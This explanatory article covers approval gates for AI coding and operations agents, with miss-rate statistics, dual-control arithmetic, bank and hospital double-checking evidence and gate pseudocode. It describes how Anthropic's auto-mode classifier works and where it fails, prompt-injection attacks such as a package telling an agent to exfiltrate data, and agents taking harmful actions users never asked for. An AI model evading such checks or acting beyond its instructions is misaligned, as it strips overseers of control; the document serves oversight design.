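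Anthropic also examined sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. The share in auto mode was 2.4%. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous systems.

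Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Claude Code, and it reports that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more code changes. In the same article, it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is more believable because it goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, although a company might also give it to limit its own responsibility.

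The next table applies several miss rates measured in the studies to the running example. The dollar figures depend on the example's assumption of $8,000 in expected daily losses without approvals.

| Who reviews the 4 hard-to-undo requests | Measured miss rate | Expected daily loss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone like Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | About 95% | $7,600 |
| Someone like Anthropic's testers early in a session | About 83% | $6,600 |
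| Someone like Yan's participants who approved each action | 40% | $3,200 |
| Auto mode, if it does as well as on the planted commands | 11% | $900 |

None of these rates comes from engineers reviewing rare changes to their own systems. The company's true figure could lie outside the range, so it shouldn't use any row as a forecast. The difference between the first two rows, about $1,000 a day, roughly indicates what fatigue could cost if reviewers had to work through many routine prompts before reaching the important ones.

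### What an automated first check should remove

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a check that lets file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run without review. The edits are exempt because version control lets the user inspect them. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that first gives a quick yes or no and deliberately errs toward blocking. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons about the action before making a final decision.

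The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This makes it harder for the agent, or an attacker who plants text in those files and pages, to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also addresses part of AWS's objection to letting a model judge risk. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

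In Anthropic's tests, this process mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the check on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history, and a short question to the user would settle whether that is allowed.

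In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which a software package contains instructions for the agent to download test files with a tool that secretly steals data, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

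His preference fits the order of steps in a policy, which is to limit what the agent can reach and then decide which of the remaining actions a person should see. An automated first check can spare the approver from reviewing harmless actions that a fixed rule can recognise, such as reading a file. It can also catch actions that the policy forbids or that the user clearly never asked for, which should go straight back to the agent with a reason.

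The check shouldn't approve a hard-to-undo action on its own. Vorwerck describes a similar filter that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions, and anything sensitive went to a person over Slack. An engineering manager at Garner Health set up auto mode so that it doesn't approve messages to other people. A vendor picked these success stories, so they show that the arrangement can work, but not that it is safe.

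Michael and Roesner (2026, *How Agents Ask for Permission*) found that in the five commercial agents they examined, the only alternative to constant permission requests tended to be an AI safeguard, which users couldn't always control. A company that relies on such a safeguard should be able to set the rules it follows and see a log of what it allowed.

Review is harder when a person sees only what the check lets through. In Anthropic's study, testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that got past auto mode, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. The software and the people seem to have missed many of the same commands. Under the example's assumptions, the extra catches would be worth about $46 a day. Reviewing four requests at an assumed three minutes each takes 12 minutes, so the review might still pay for itself, but only by a small margin after counting the waiting and interruptions.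 Better information in the request could make the review far more useful.

### When one blocking approver is enough

Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action runs, and m the chance that the approver approves a harmful request. Requiring one person's approval reduces the expected loss per request by pL(1 − m), from pL to pLm.

For a hard-to-undo request in the example, the expected loss pL is 0.005 × $400,000 = $2,000. An approver who misses 86.4% of harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, prevents about $270 of that and leaves about $1,730. The prompt is worth sending, but it doesn't make the action safe. If 0.5% of the production changes that engineers can roll back are also harmful, and each harmful change costs $5,000 before someone reverses it, the expected loss is only $25 per request even when the approver misses every harmful one.

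One blocking approver is therefore enough for those 16 changes if an engineer is at the keyboard and each request shows what will change. One is also enough for other actions where the possible loss is small or recoverable, as long as requests stay rare. For the 4 hard-to-undo actions, the measured miss rates are too high to rely on one person's approval, and a second approver would help only if they caught what the first one missed.

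The user who started the agent knows best whether they asked for an action but, as in the Kiro case, their approval isn't an independent check. They can still be the single approver when the action affects only their own project. If it affects a system that other people depend on, the single approver should be someone else, even if the agent has to wait longer.

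## Adding a second approver

A second approver stops one dishonest or compromised person from approving a harmful action alone. This protection requires only that the gate enforce the rule. A second approver may also catch an honest mistake that the first missed, but that depends on how independently the two judge the request. Banks and hospitals have relied on double-checking for decades, but the evidence that it catches mistakes is weaker than its popularity suggests.

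### Protection against one bad approver

Suppose an attacker has stolen one approver's login and planted text that leads the agent to propose deleting a customer database. If the policy requires only one approval, the attacker can approve the deletion alone. If it requires two, the attacker must also steal a second login or fool a second approver.

Let q be the chance that an attacker controls a given approver's account, and N the number of people entitled to approve. The attacker controls at least one account with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, and at least two with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N − Nq(1 − q)^(N−1). For the five approvers in the running example and an assumed q of 1%, these probabilities are 4.9% and 0.1%. With 20 approvers, the chance that the attacker controls at least two accounts rises to 1.7%, so adding approvers to get faster answers weakens the protection.

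The formula assumes that an attacker compromises accounts one at a time, but an attacker who takes over the company's login system gets all of them at once. An administrator who can add accounts to the approver pool or lower the number of approvals required can also bypass the rule alone, so changes to the approval rules should require two people too.

AI companies use dual control in this way to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company can't take the copy back. When Anthropic activated stronger security measures for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to the weights among more than 100 controls. OpenAI wrote in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that access to storage containing model weights requires multi-party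 approval. Both companies are mainly guarding against theft by an insider, or by someone using an insider's account. Their practice is a good precedent for using dual control for security, but it isn't evidence about whether second approvers catch mistakes.

### How often two approvers miss the same request

Let m be each approver's miss rate and m₂ the chance that both approve the same harmful request. If their misses were unrelated, m₂ would be m × m. In practice, two people tend to overlook some of the same things. The correlation r measures how strongly their misses go together: it is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both people always miss the same requests. For two events that each have probability m, the definition is

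r = (m₂ − m²) / (m − m²).

The top of the fraction is how far joint misses exceed the chance level. The bottom is the most they could exceed it by, because two people can't both miss more often than one of them does. Solving for m₂ gives

m₂ = m² + r·m(1 − m).

If two approvers each miss 20% of harmful requests and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), both miss 0.2² = 4% of harmful requests. If their misses have a correlation of r = 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%, three times as many.

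r can reach 0.5 even if the approvers never talk to each other. Suppose two-thirds of harmful requests are so obvious that nobody misses them, and the rest are disguised well enough that each approver independently misses 60% of them. Each approver then misses 0.6/3 = 20% of all harmful requests, and both miss 0.6²/3 = 12%. Better information about the disguised requests would lower that 12%, but keeping the approvers apart wouldn't.

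The testers in Anthropic's study missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If two such people missed commands independently, both would miss 75% of them (0.864²). Getting that below 10% would take 16 people, and the invented company has five approvers. These figures are calculated, because Anthropic didn't test pairs, and the result would be worse if both people tended to miss the same commands.

The same testers added little when they came after Anthropic's automated check. A second check has to be good as well as independent.

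### When a second approver is worth the cost

Approvers sometimes reject harmless requests by mistake, and adding a second approver who can veto makes this more common. If each approver wrongly rejects a share f of harmless requests and one rejection is enough to stop the action, two independent approvers wrongly stop 1 − (1 − f)² of them, or 5.9% if we assume f is 3%. In the running example, 3.98 of the 4 hard-to-undo requests each day are harmless, so wrongful rejections would rise from about one every eight working days to one every four. The requester can usually explain and resubmit, so most of these rejections cause only a delay and some irritation.

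With p again the chance that a request is harmful and L the loss if the action runs, the second approver reduces the expected loss by p·L·(m − m₂), and is worth having if that exceeds the cost of the extra review. Substituting the formula for m₂ turns the benefit into

p·L·m(1 − m)(1 − r).

In the running example, p·L is $2,000 for each hard-to-undo request. With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, a second approver is worth $2,000 × 0.08 = $160 per request, or $640 a day for all four requests. The table gives the value for other miss rates under the example's assumptions.

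| Each approver misses | Both miss if r = 0 | Value per request | Both miss if r = 0.5 | Value per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | $320 | 12% | $160 |
| 50% | 25% | $500 | 37.5% | $250 |
| 86.4% | 75% | $235 | 81% | $118 |

A second approver is worth most when each approver misses half of the harmful requests. A very careful first approver leaves little for the second to catch, and if both are careless, the second misses most of what the first missed. For a company whose approvers resemble Anthropic's testers, a second approver would be worth at most $235 per request. Showing a single approver better information might be worth far more, since cutting the miss rate from 86.4% to 50% would save $728 per request. Such a company should improve the information in its requests before adding a second approver.

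The cost of the extra review includes the approver's time, the interruption and additional wrongful rejections. If these come to $20 per request, then with the same p, m and r, a second approver breaks even when the possible loss is $20 / (0.005 × 0.08) = $50,000. This is the limit used earlier to sort actions, and it would change with the assumed cost. It also depends on r, rising to $250,000 if the two approvers think so much alike that r is 0.9.

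For the 16 production changes that engineers can roll back, the expected loss was $25 per request. A second approver would save about $2 of that, so one approver is enough. These figures exclude the cost of waiting for a second answer, which depends mostly on whether the agent can do other work in the meantime.

### Two failures at Citi

Citibank's payment to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon shows how highly correlated approvers' mistakes can be. Citibank handled payments on a loan to Revlon, and on 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. According to the district court's opinion, the bank's software required staff to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then fill in three fields to direct the principal to an internal account so that it stayed in the bank. A contractor filled in only one field, another contractor checked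 the entry, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval. All three believed that one field was enough, and the bank sent out nearly $900 million of its own money.

If three people each missed 20% of errors independently, fewer than one error in 100 would get past all three. But these three shared a mistaken belief about the software, so they all missed the same error. The final on-screen warning mentioned that funds would leave the bank, but gave no amount. Showing "$900 million will leave the bank" would probably have helped more than adding a fourth approver.

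Recovering the money took years. According to the law firm Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*, lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others refused to give back more than $500 million. In February 2021, a district court sided with the lenders who refused, but an appeals court vacated that ruling in September 2022.

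In the second case, which did no damage, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion in April 2024 when it meant to send $280, according to a Financial Times report republished in The Irish Times as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). A sanctions filter had stopped four small payments to an escrow account in Brazil. The bank cleared them, but they remained stuck, so its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The screen's amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official, assigned to check the transaction before it was processed, also missed the error.

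A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment had posted, and Citi reversed it several hours later. No money left the bank. Citi argued in a statement to Fortune that a payment of that size could never have gone out and that its other controls would have stopped it (Estrada, 2025, *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*). The bank didn't confirm the amount.

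The third employee had different evidence from the first two, and may also have been more alert. The first two were dealing with the payment entry, while the third was looking at what it had done to the balances. Someone approving an agent's action would similarly benefit from seeing what it would do before it runs. $81 trillion is far more than any bank has, so a fixed limit in the software could have rejected the entry without relying on anyone's attention.

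Citi had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report seen by the Financial Times. There is no comprehensive count for other banks, because they don't have to report near misses to regulators.

### Whether people check less carefully in pairs

The break-even formula assumes that an approver is as careful in a pair as alone. That may be too optimistic, because people tend to put less effort into a task when others share it, which psychologists call "social loafing".

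In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), the psychologist Dietlind Cymek had people check an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or sharing the checking with a partner. Partners who expected only the team to be evaluated each did fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined result was no better than one person's. But when partners expected individual feedback, each checked about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

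A drop of that size could make dual control worse than a single approver. Suppose someone who catches 80% of harmful requests alone catches 25% fewer in a pair, or 60%. Each approver's miss rate then rises from 20% to 40%. If r is 0.5, both approvers miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 28% of harmful requests, more than the 20% one person would miss alone. Even if r is 0, the pair misses 16%, which is only slightly better than one approver and takes twice the work.

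Later experiments were more favourable to pairs. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search 320 blurred images for the letter E. The images imitated mammograms, and only 32 contained the letter. The first experiment had a final sample of 60 people. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team but couldn't see their partner's findings. Their computers weren't connected, and Cymek combined the inspectors' results afterwards.

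People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, and pairs found 70.9%. Two independent people at the solo rate would have found 64.9%. People who thought they were in a team also did slightly better individually, finding 50% and 46%, although that difference could be due to chance. Those individual rates give an r of less than 0.1.

That is encouraging, but a low correlation is more likely in this task than in approving an agent's actions. Everyone can recognize an E, so misses are mostly lapses of attention, which are fairly random. Someone who approves the deletion of a database may not know that the finance team still uses it once a quarter, and a second approver from their own team may not know either, however carefully both of them read the request.

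In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, so the partner appeared to miss all nine remaining targets. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. They still found 34% of the nine targets, about the same as people working alone, and Cymek saw no clear advantage for either method.

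Earlier laboratory work that Cymek describes found a larger problem. People in the second position checked substantially less when they had other tasks to do at the same time and could see a reliable partner's decisions. Approvers nearly always have other work, so their situation is closer to the one in these earlier studies. Still, the later experiments are a reason not to assume that a second approver will always check less.

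### What hospitals have learned from double-checking

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. The review concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors or harm. An older comparison, described in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without it. Its researchers questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically.

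The most detailed observations come from a children's hospital in Sydney, where trained observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in 2016. Hospital policy required a second check for 3,563 of these doses. The check was supposed to be independent, meaning the nurses shouldn't tell each other what they expected to find. Only 36 checks, or 1%, met that standard. For 92.5% of the doses, one nurse gave the other some of the details first.

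Errors were about as common with a double-check (72 per 100 doses) as without a complete one (71 per 100). These figures count any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so most readers would consider many of them minor. The group without a complete check was also small, and the results don't rule out a moderate benefit. But the checks took a lot of nursing time for no detectable benefit. Each took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

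The observers saw too few truly independent checks to tell whether they work. A controlled simulation with emergency and intensive-care nurses was slightly more encouraging. Only 7 of 21 pairs assigned to double-check found the planted errors, but that was more than the 2 of 22 pairs assigned to single-check.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, warns that a documented check isn't necessarily an independent one. Similarly, two names in an approval log show that two accounts approved an action, but an auditor needs other evidence to know whether the second person reviewed it.

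Breast screening offers better data on what a second person adds. Two readers examine each woman's X-rays, and either can suggest recalling her for further tests. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screens in which the second reader didn't know the first one's decision. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. So the second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13%, but also added 530 recalls that found none. Adding a second approver with a veto involves the same tradeoff, although harmful requests may be easier or harder to spot than tumours.

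### Whether to hide the first verdict

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,119,191 women screened at 43 centres in England. Some centres hid the first reader's decision from the second and others didn't. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. Seeing the decision seems to have swayed some second readers.

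But the effect appeared only when the first reader had recalled the woman. When the first reader had not, second readers recalled about 2.3% of women attending their first screening, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. This result is more relevant to approvals, because a rejection usually closes the request. The second approver's answer therefore matters only when the first has approved, which corresponds to finding nothing wrong. Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in how many cancers the two methods detected. Their comparison has a weakness, since different centres used different methods, and even first readers, who had no earlier decision to see, recalled fewer women at centres that used blinding.

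A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite supports hiding the first reader's decision from the second. Screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the decision and 76% when they could, although hiding it also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. Unlike the English programme, the Dutch one had no third reader to settle disagreements.

The case for hiding the first approver's verdict from the second is therefore plausible but unproven. Hiding it is easy, so a policy should probably do it anyway. The Sydney observations suggest that telling people to be independent isn't enough. In UK breast screening, second readers can choose to see the first reader's opinion, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. An approval gate shouldn't let the second approver see the first verdict until they have given their own.

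If the gate contacts a second approver only after the first has approved, the notification reveals the first approver's decision. To avoid this, the gate can notify both people at once and hide the number of approvals so far from both. If the policy requires time between the approvals, the gate can send the second notification after a fixed delay, whatever the first person answered. Some people will then review requests that a colleague has already rejected, but at a rejection rate of 3% that wastes little time. Approvers should also keep their opinions out of shared chat channels until both have answered, because a comment like "looks fine to me" could influence the other approver.

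Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a person's face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027. It doesn't apply to an agent that manages servers, but its wording is a useful model for a company's own policy because it requires separate verification by competent people, while many internal rules require only two signatures.

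### Rules for choosing and instructing the two approvers

As in the Kiro case, the person running the agent counts as a requester along with it, so their approval can't be one of the two. An engineer who asked the agent to clean up old databases has already decided the cleanup is a good idea and is likely to share any mistaken assumption in the instructions.

Nobody should approve their own request, directly or indirectly. An approver who changes the proposed action becomes a requester, and the changed version needs approval from two other people. One person with two accounts counts as one approver. Approvers also shouldn't let an AI assistant answer for them, because the log could then show two approvals when no human had judged the action. The gate can enforce most of these rules by comparing verified identities, but only training and audits can stop approvers from delegating their decisions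 to an assistant.

The two approvers should start from different evidence. At Citi, the person who looked at account balances caught what two people dealing with the payment entry had missed. For the database deletion, the policy could assign the checks like this:

| | Main question | Evidence to consult |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer who runs the database systems | Is this the right database, and could we restore it? | The exact target of the tool call and the result of the latest restore test |
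| Someone from the team that owns the data | Does anybody still need it? | Recent access records, scheduled reports and any legal duty to keep the data |

If two approvers divide the work and each looks only at their own part, each possible error gets only one check. Suppose they would jointly miss 12% of harmful requests if both reviewed the whole request, as in the example with r = 0.5. Dividing the work then helps only if each person misses less than 12% of the problems in their own part. A specialist with good evidence might manage that, but it's safer to ask both for a verdict on the whole request after they have checked their own part.

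The gate should record each approver's answer separately, and someone should give each approver individual feedback. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, expecting individual feedback was enough to restore the advantage of working in pairs. Reviewing a few of each person's decisions every month would create that expectation with little effort. Each approver should also know that the action won't get a further check, since it's easier to approve something without checking it carefully when another person seems responsible for the final decision.

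A single approver should be able to ask for a second opinion even when the policy requires only one. In the Sydney hospital, nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which it was optional. Errors occurred in 29 per 100 of those doses, compared with 37 per 100 of the others. The check may not explain the whole difference, because the nurses who asked for one may have differed in other ways, such as being less busy. But an approver who asks for help has usually noticed something odd about the request, and can use the gate to bring in a colleague without first influencing that colleague's judgment.

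## Running approvals while the agent keeps working

Two approvers are rarely available at the same time, so a request that needs both usually has to wait. Asynchronous approval lets the agent keep working in the meantime. It also makes the approval process harder to build, because conditions can change between the proposal and the action. A database that was idle when the agent made its request may be in use an hour later, when the action runs.

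### From request to result

Suppose the agent asks to delete the old customer database. The pseudocode shows what the gate does when the policy requires two approvals.

```
submit(action, requester):
    save a request with a new ID, the exact action, its context,
        the policy version, the facts that must stay true, a deadline
    notify every eligible approver except the requester
    return the request ID and "pending" to the agent

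answer(request, person, verdict):
    stop unless the request is open and this person may answer it
    record the verdict (one per person)
    if the verdict is "reject": close the request and report to the agent
    if two people have approved: execute(request)

execute(request):
    mark the request as started; stop if it already has that mark
    if the policy, permissions or saved facts no longer fit:
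        cancel the request and report why
    otherwise:
        run the saved action with the request ID attached
        record the result and report it to the agent
```

The gate saves the request before notifying anyone, so a crash can't leave approvers with an email about a request that no longer exists. AWS recommends saving the full context at this point too, including the data the agent used and the possible consequences. This context is too long for a notification, so approvers can read it on the authenticated page where they answer.

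An agent can keep working while a call awaits approval if the system immediately returns a request ID. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system that does this for the 20 of its 85 tools that require approval. The system saves a snapshot of the call's inputs and gives the agent the ID and an estimated waiting time. The agent can then start another task, tell the user about the delay or plan an alternative. If the approver agrees, the system resumes the call from the snapshot; otherwise, it tells the agent why the call was refused.

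After the second approval, the gate should run the saved action itself instead of telling the agent to try again, because an agent can lose track of what people approved. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 retail tasks each, such as cancelling an order, and ran every task once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions, but they left 7 of the 300 approved ones unfinished, sometimes asking again for an approval they already had.

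The software that pauses and resumes agents lost far more. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to run 336 of 672 approved actions in the same study. It recorded the approvals but didn't put the approved step back on its schedule after a pause in a workflow with parallel or routed branches. Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in one message, and lost none when they arrived separately.

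These faults leave the action undone, which is the safer way to fail, although it means an approved repair may never run. Deng and colleagues also found the opposite fault in 4 of the 59 public workflows they tested, which were built with n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. Those four went ahead after a person had clicked Reject, and three of them never checked whether the answer was yes or no. Deng and colleagues picked cases likely to expose problems, so their figures don't show how common the faults are in real use. But they are a good reason to check that a gate acts on both answers, because the approval screen looks the same whether or not the Reject button is connected to anything.

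The final report to the agent should restate the exact action as well as the outcome. One model in the study, GPT-6.1-Sol, completed all 150 approved tasks when the approval message did this, compared with 142 when it didn't. The improvement came from only three distinct tasks and could be due to chance, but restating the action takes almost no effort.

### One exact action, once, if the facts still hold

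An approval should name one exact action and work only once, and the gate should check it again just before the action runs.

The exact action means the tool, the target and all the inputs. "Approve the database cleanup" would leave the agent to decide which databases to delete. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, likewise requires the approval to cover the actual operation and its terms. A gate can enforce this with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text of the action. The gate in *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) first rewrites each action in a standard form, so that two calls with the same inputs in a different order get the same fingerprint. If the agent changes the target after the approval, the fingerprint changes and the old approval no longer matches.

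Single use matters because people judge an action at a particular time. Permission to delete a database called `test_copy` in March shouldn't cover a different database given the same name in June. Repeats can also happen by accident. If the connection drops after the gate sends the deletion command, the gate may have no record of whether the tool received it. If the command carries the request ID, a tool that has already handled that ID can return the earlier result instead of acting again. Fatmi sent a prototype a million duplicate requests from 64 workers at once, and it ran none of them twice. The test used one machine and Fatmi's own tools, and an outside payment service may not be as reliable. If a tool can't detect duplicates, a person should find out what happened before anyone retries.

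Pan and Hou's system builds the ID from selected inputs and, by default, returns the earlier result for any match within 24 hours. This catches accidental repeats, but it could also block an intended second restart of the same server. A fresh ID for each request avoids that problem but doesn't catch an agent that submits the same request twice, so the gate should show approvers any identical request that is still open.

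The check before execution covers changes since approval. In another test by Deng and colleagues, a person approved a bank transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account, but another authorised payment went through first. All four transfers of this kind still ran with each of the three models, although the reserve was no longer there. When the person withdrew one transfer and approved a different one, the software ran the old transfer before it processed the new message. The bank's payment tool won't necessarily prevent such errors, because it may accept any payment that the balance covers. *BizAgentBench* includes an account that holds $60 and must always keep $20. A $60 payment succeeds but breaks the rule, and a later refund doesn't repair the breach.

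The gate should therefore check that the current policy still allows the action with these approvals, that the requester still has permission, and that the facts the approvers relied on are still true. For the database, those facts might be that nobody has opened it since the request and that the tested backup still exists. Fatmi's design compares a fingerprint of the system's state. This is strict, but if the fingerprint covered a whole busy server, almost any activity would void the approval within minutes. A short list of facts for each type of action is more practical. If any of them has changed, the gate cancels the request, and the agent can submit a new one with current information.

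*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) puts this check in the one component that holds the credentials for the action. That component compares the approval record with the item people reviewed, the policy version and the path the workflow took. The evidence comes from reconstructing 271,035 recorded traces and from tests on artificial workflow plans, so it supports the record-keeping more than any claim about prevented accidents. Even this design leaves a moment between the check and the action, so where the target system allows it, the command itself should include the condition, as in "delete this database only if nobody has opened it since 09:00".

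### How AWS Multi-party approval works

Amazon Web Services launched an M-of-N approval system in June 2025 as part of its backup service (AWS, 2025). An administrator creates a team, invites approvers and sets how many of them must agree. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, the team becomes active once every invited person has accepted. From then on, the administrator needs the team's approval to change its members, change the number of approvals required or delete the team.

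According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, when someone attempts a protected operation, AWS first checks that person's ordinary permissions. If they are sufficient, the operation becomes pending and AWS emails the approvers a link to a web portal. The portal shows the operation, the requester, the account and region the request came from, the time it was made and any comment from the requester. The approvers then approve or reject the request, and since February 2026 they must also enter an emailed six-digit code within 10 minutes. AWS (2026) added the code so that an administrator of the login system can't vote in an approver's name by resetting that person's credentials.

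When a team of five needs three approvals, AWS runs the operation automatically once the third arrives. The operation uses the requester's permissions and runs only if the requester still has them. This check doesn't cover whether the approvers' reasons still hold.

A session lasts 24 hours. The system fails closed, because a missing response counts as a rejection and so does an expired session. But the list of request statuses has no separate entry for expired requests, so an auditor has to check the individual responses to see whether anyone considered the request. Approvers get no email about the outcome and have to look it up in the portal.

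AWS describes a required number of approvals but no veto, so a rejection apparently only reduces the number of people left who could approve. Suppose five people each miss 20% of harmful requests independently, and the policy requires two approvals. If one rejection closes a request, a harmful one gets through only when the first two people to answer both miss the problem, which happens 4% of the time. Without a veto, if all five eventually answer, at least two of them approve a harmful request 26% of the time. The benefit calculated earlier for a second approver assumed that one rejection stops the action, so a company that builds its own gate should include that rule.

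The service covers only operations that AWS has chosen. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* names four for isolated backup vaults in AWS Backup: granting access to a vault from a recovery account, revoking that access, attaching an approval team to a vault, and detaching one. By May 2026, AWS (2026) had added the import of root certificates, which determine what other certificates a system trusts, in its payment cryptography service. The invented company therefore couldn't use the service to approve its own database deletions, but it could copy most of the design. AWS advises against using the service for operations that must run immediately or whose risk doesn't justify managing a team.

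The data platform Snowflake made a similar feature generally available in August 2026. According to Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026), an administrator can't carry out a protected operation, such as disabling multi-factor authentication, until at least one other authorised person approves it. For an agent's requests, the company would need to raise that minimum to two.

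### Three ways to build the wait

A company that writes its own approval gate still needs a way to hold a request for hours and pass the answer back. AWS Step Functions, which runs multi-step workflows, does this with a callback. The workflow pauses and issues a task token, a code that identifies the paused step. The company's approval application shows the request to the reviewers and returns the token with a success or a failure. The reviewers never handle the token, because the application holds the credentials.

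The agent also needs somewhere to run while approvals are pending. AWS's hosting service for agents, AgentCore, lets an agent acknowledge a request immediately and collect approvals in the background. AWS says the code that waits for reviewers must not block the service's health checks, or the session ends after 15 minutes without a response.

Cloudflare Workflows can hold a request for months. Cloudflare has a separate method for agents that write small programs to call their tools. The software saves the name and inputs of the call that needs approval, then stops the program. After approval, it restarts the program, takes the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them, and makes the approved call. The logged results may be hours old, so the gate still has to recheck the facts.

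The OpenID Foundation's CIBA standard (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, 2021) was designed to let a person approve something on a different device, usually a phone. An application sends the login provider the person's identifier and, optionally, a short message to display. The provider returns a request ID and contacts the phone. The application can then check for the outcome at intervals, receive a notice that it is ready, or receive it directly. If the person agrees, the application gets an access token, a credential it can present to other services.

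An access token can often be used many times before it expires, so it grants too much permission for a single deletion. A companion standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the application describe the exact action in its request, but the service that receives the token still has to enforce that description. CIBA's main advantage is that the login provider establishes who answered the approval request.

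| | Step Functions callback | Cloudflare Workflows | CIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can answer | Anyone the company's approval application admits | Anyone the developer's code admits | One person, identified by the login provider |
| How the answer returns | The application sends back the task token | The developer's code approves or rejects the stored workflow | The provider issues or refuses an access token |
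| Getting two approvals | The application counts them before it returns the token | Sample code counts them | The company sends two requests and counts the answers |

None of these mechanisms sets rules for who may approve what or for checking that the facts behind a request are still true. A company can usually pick the mechanism that fits its existing systems and write those rules itself. CIBA can also be combined with either of the others, since it collects a person's answer and they manage the paused work.

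### How long it takes to get two answers

Asking a whole pool at once can be surprisingly fast. Suppose N people reply independently after an average time t, and that someone who hasn't replied yet is always equally likely to do so in the next minute, however long the request has been open. (Statisticians call this an exponential distribution.) Together, the N people produce a first answer N times as fast as one person would, so it takes t/N on average. That leaves N − 1 people. The time they have already waited makes no difference under this assumption, so the next answer takes another t/(N − 1). The expected time to the k-th answer is therefore

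t·(1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − k + 1)),

a sum with k terms. With the example's assumed reply time of 60 minutes, two answers from five people take 60 × (1/5 + 1/4) = 27 minutes. The table compares this with other arrangements, all calculated from the same assumption.

| Who receives the request | Answers needed | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 1 | 60 minutes |
| Any of five people | 1 | 12 minutes |
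| Two named people, one after the other | 2 | 120 minutes |
| Two named people at once | 2 | 90 minutes |
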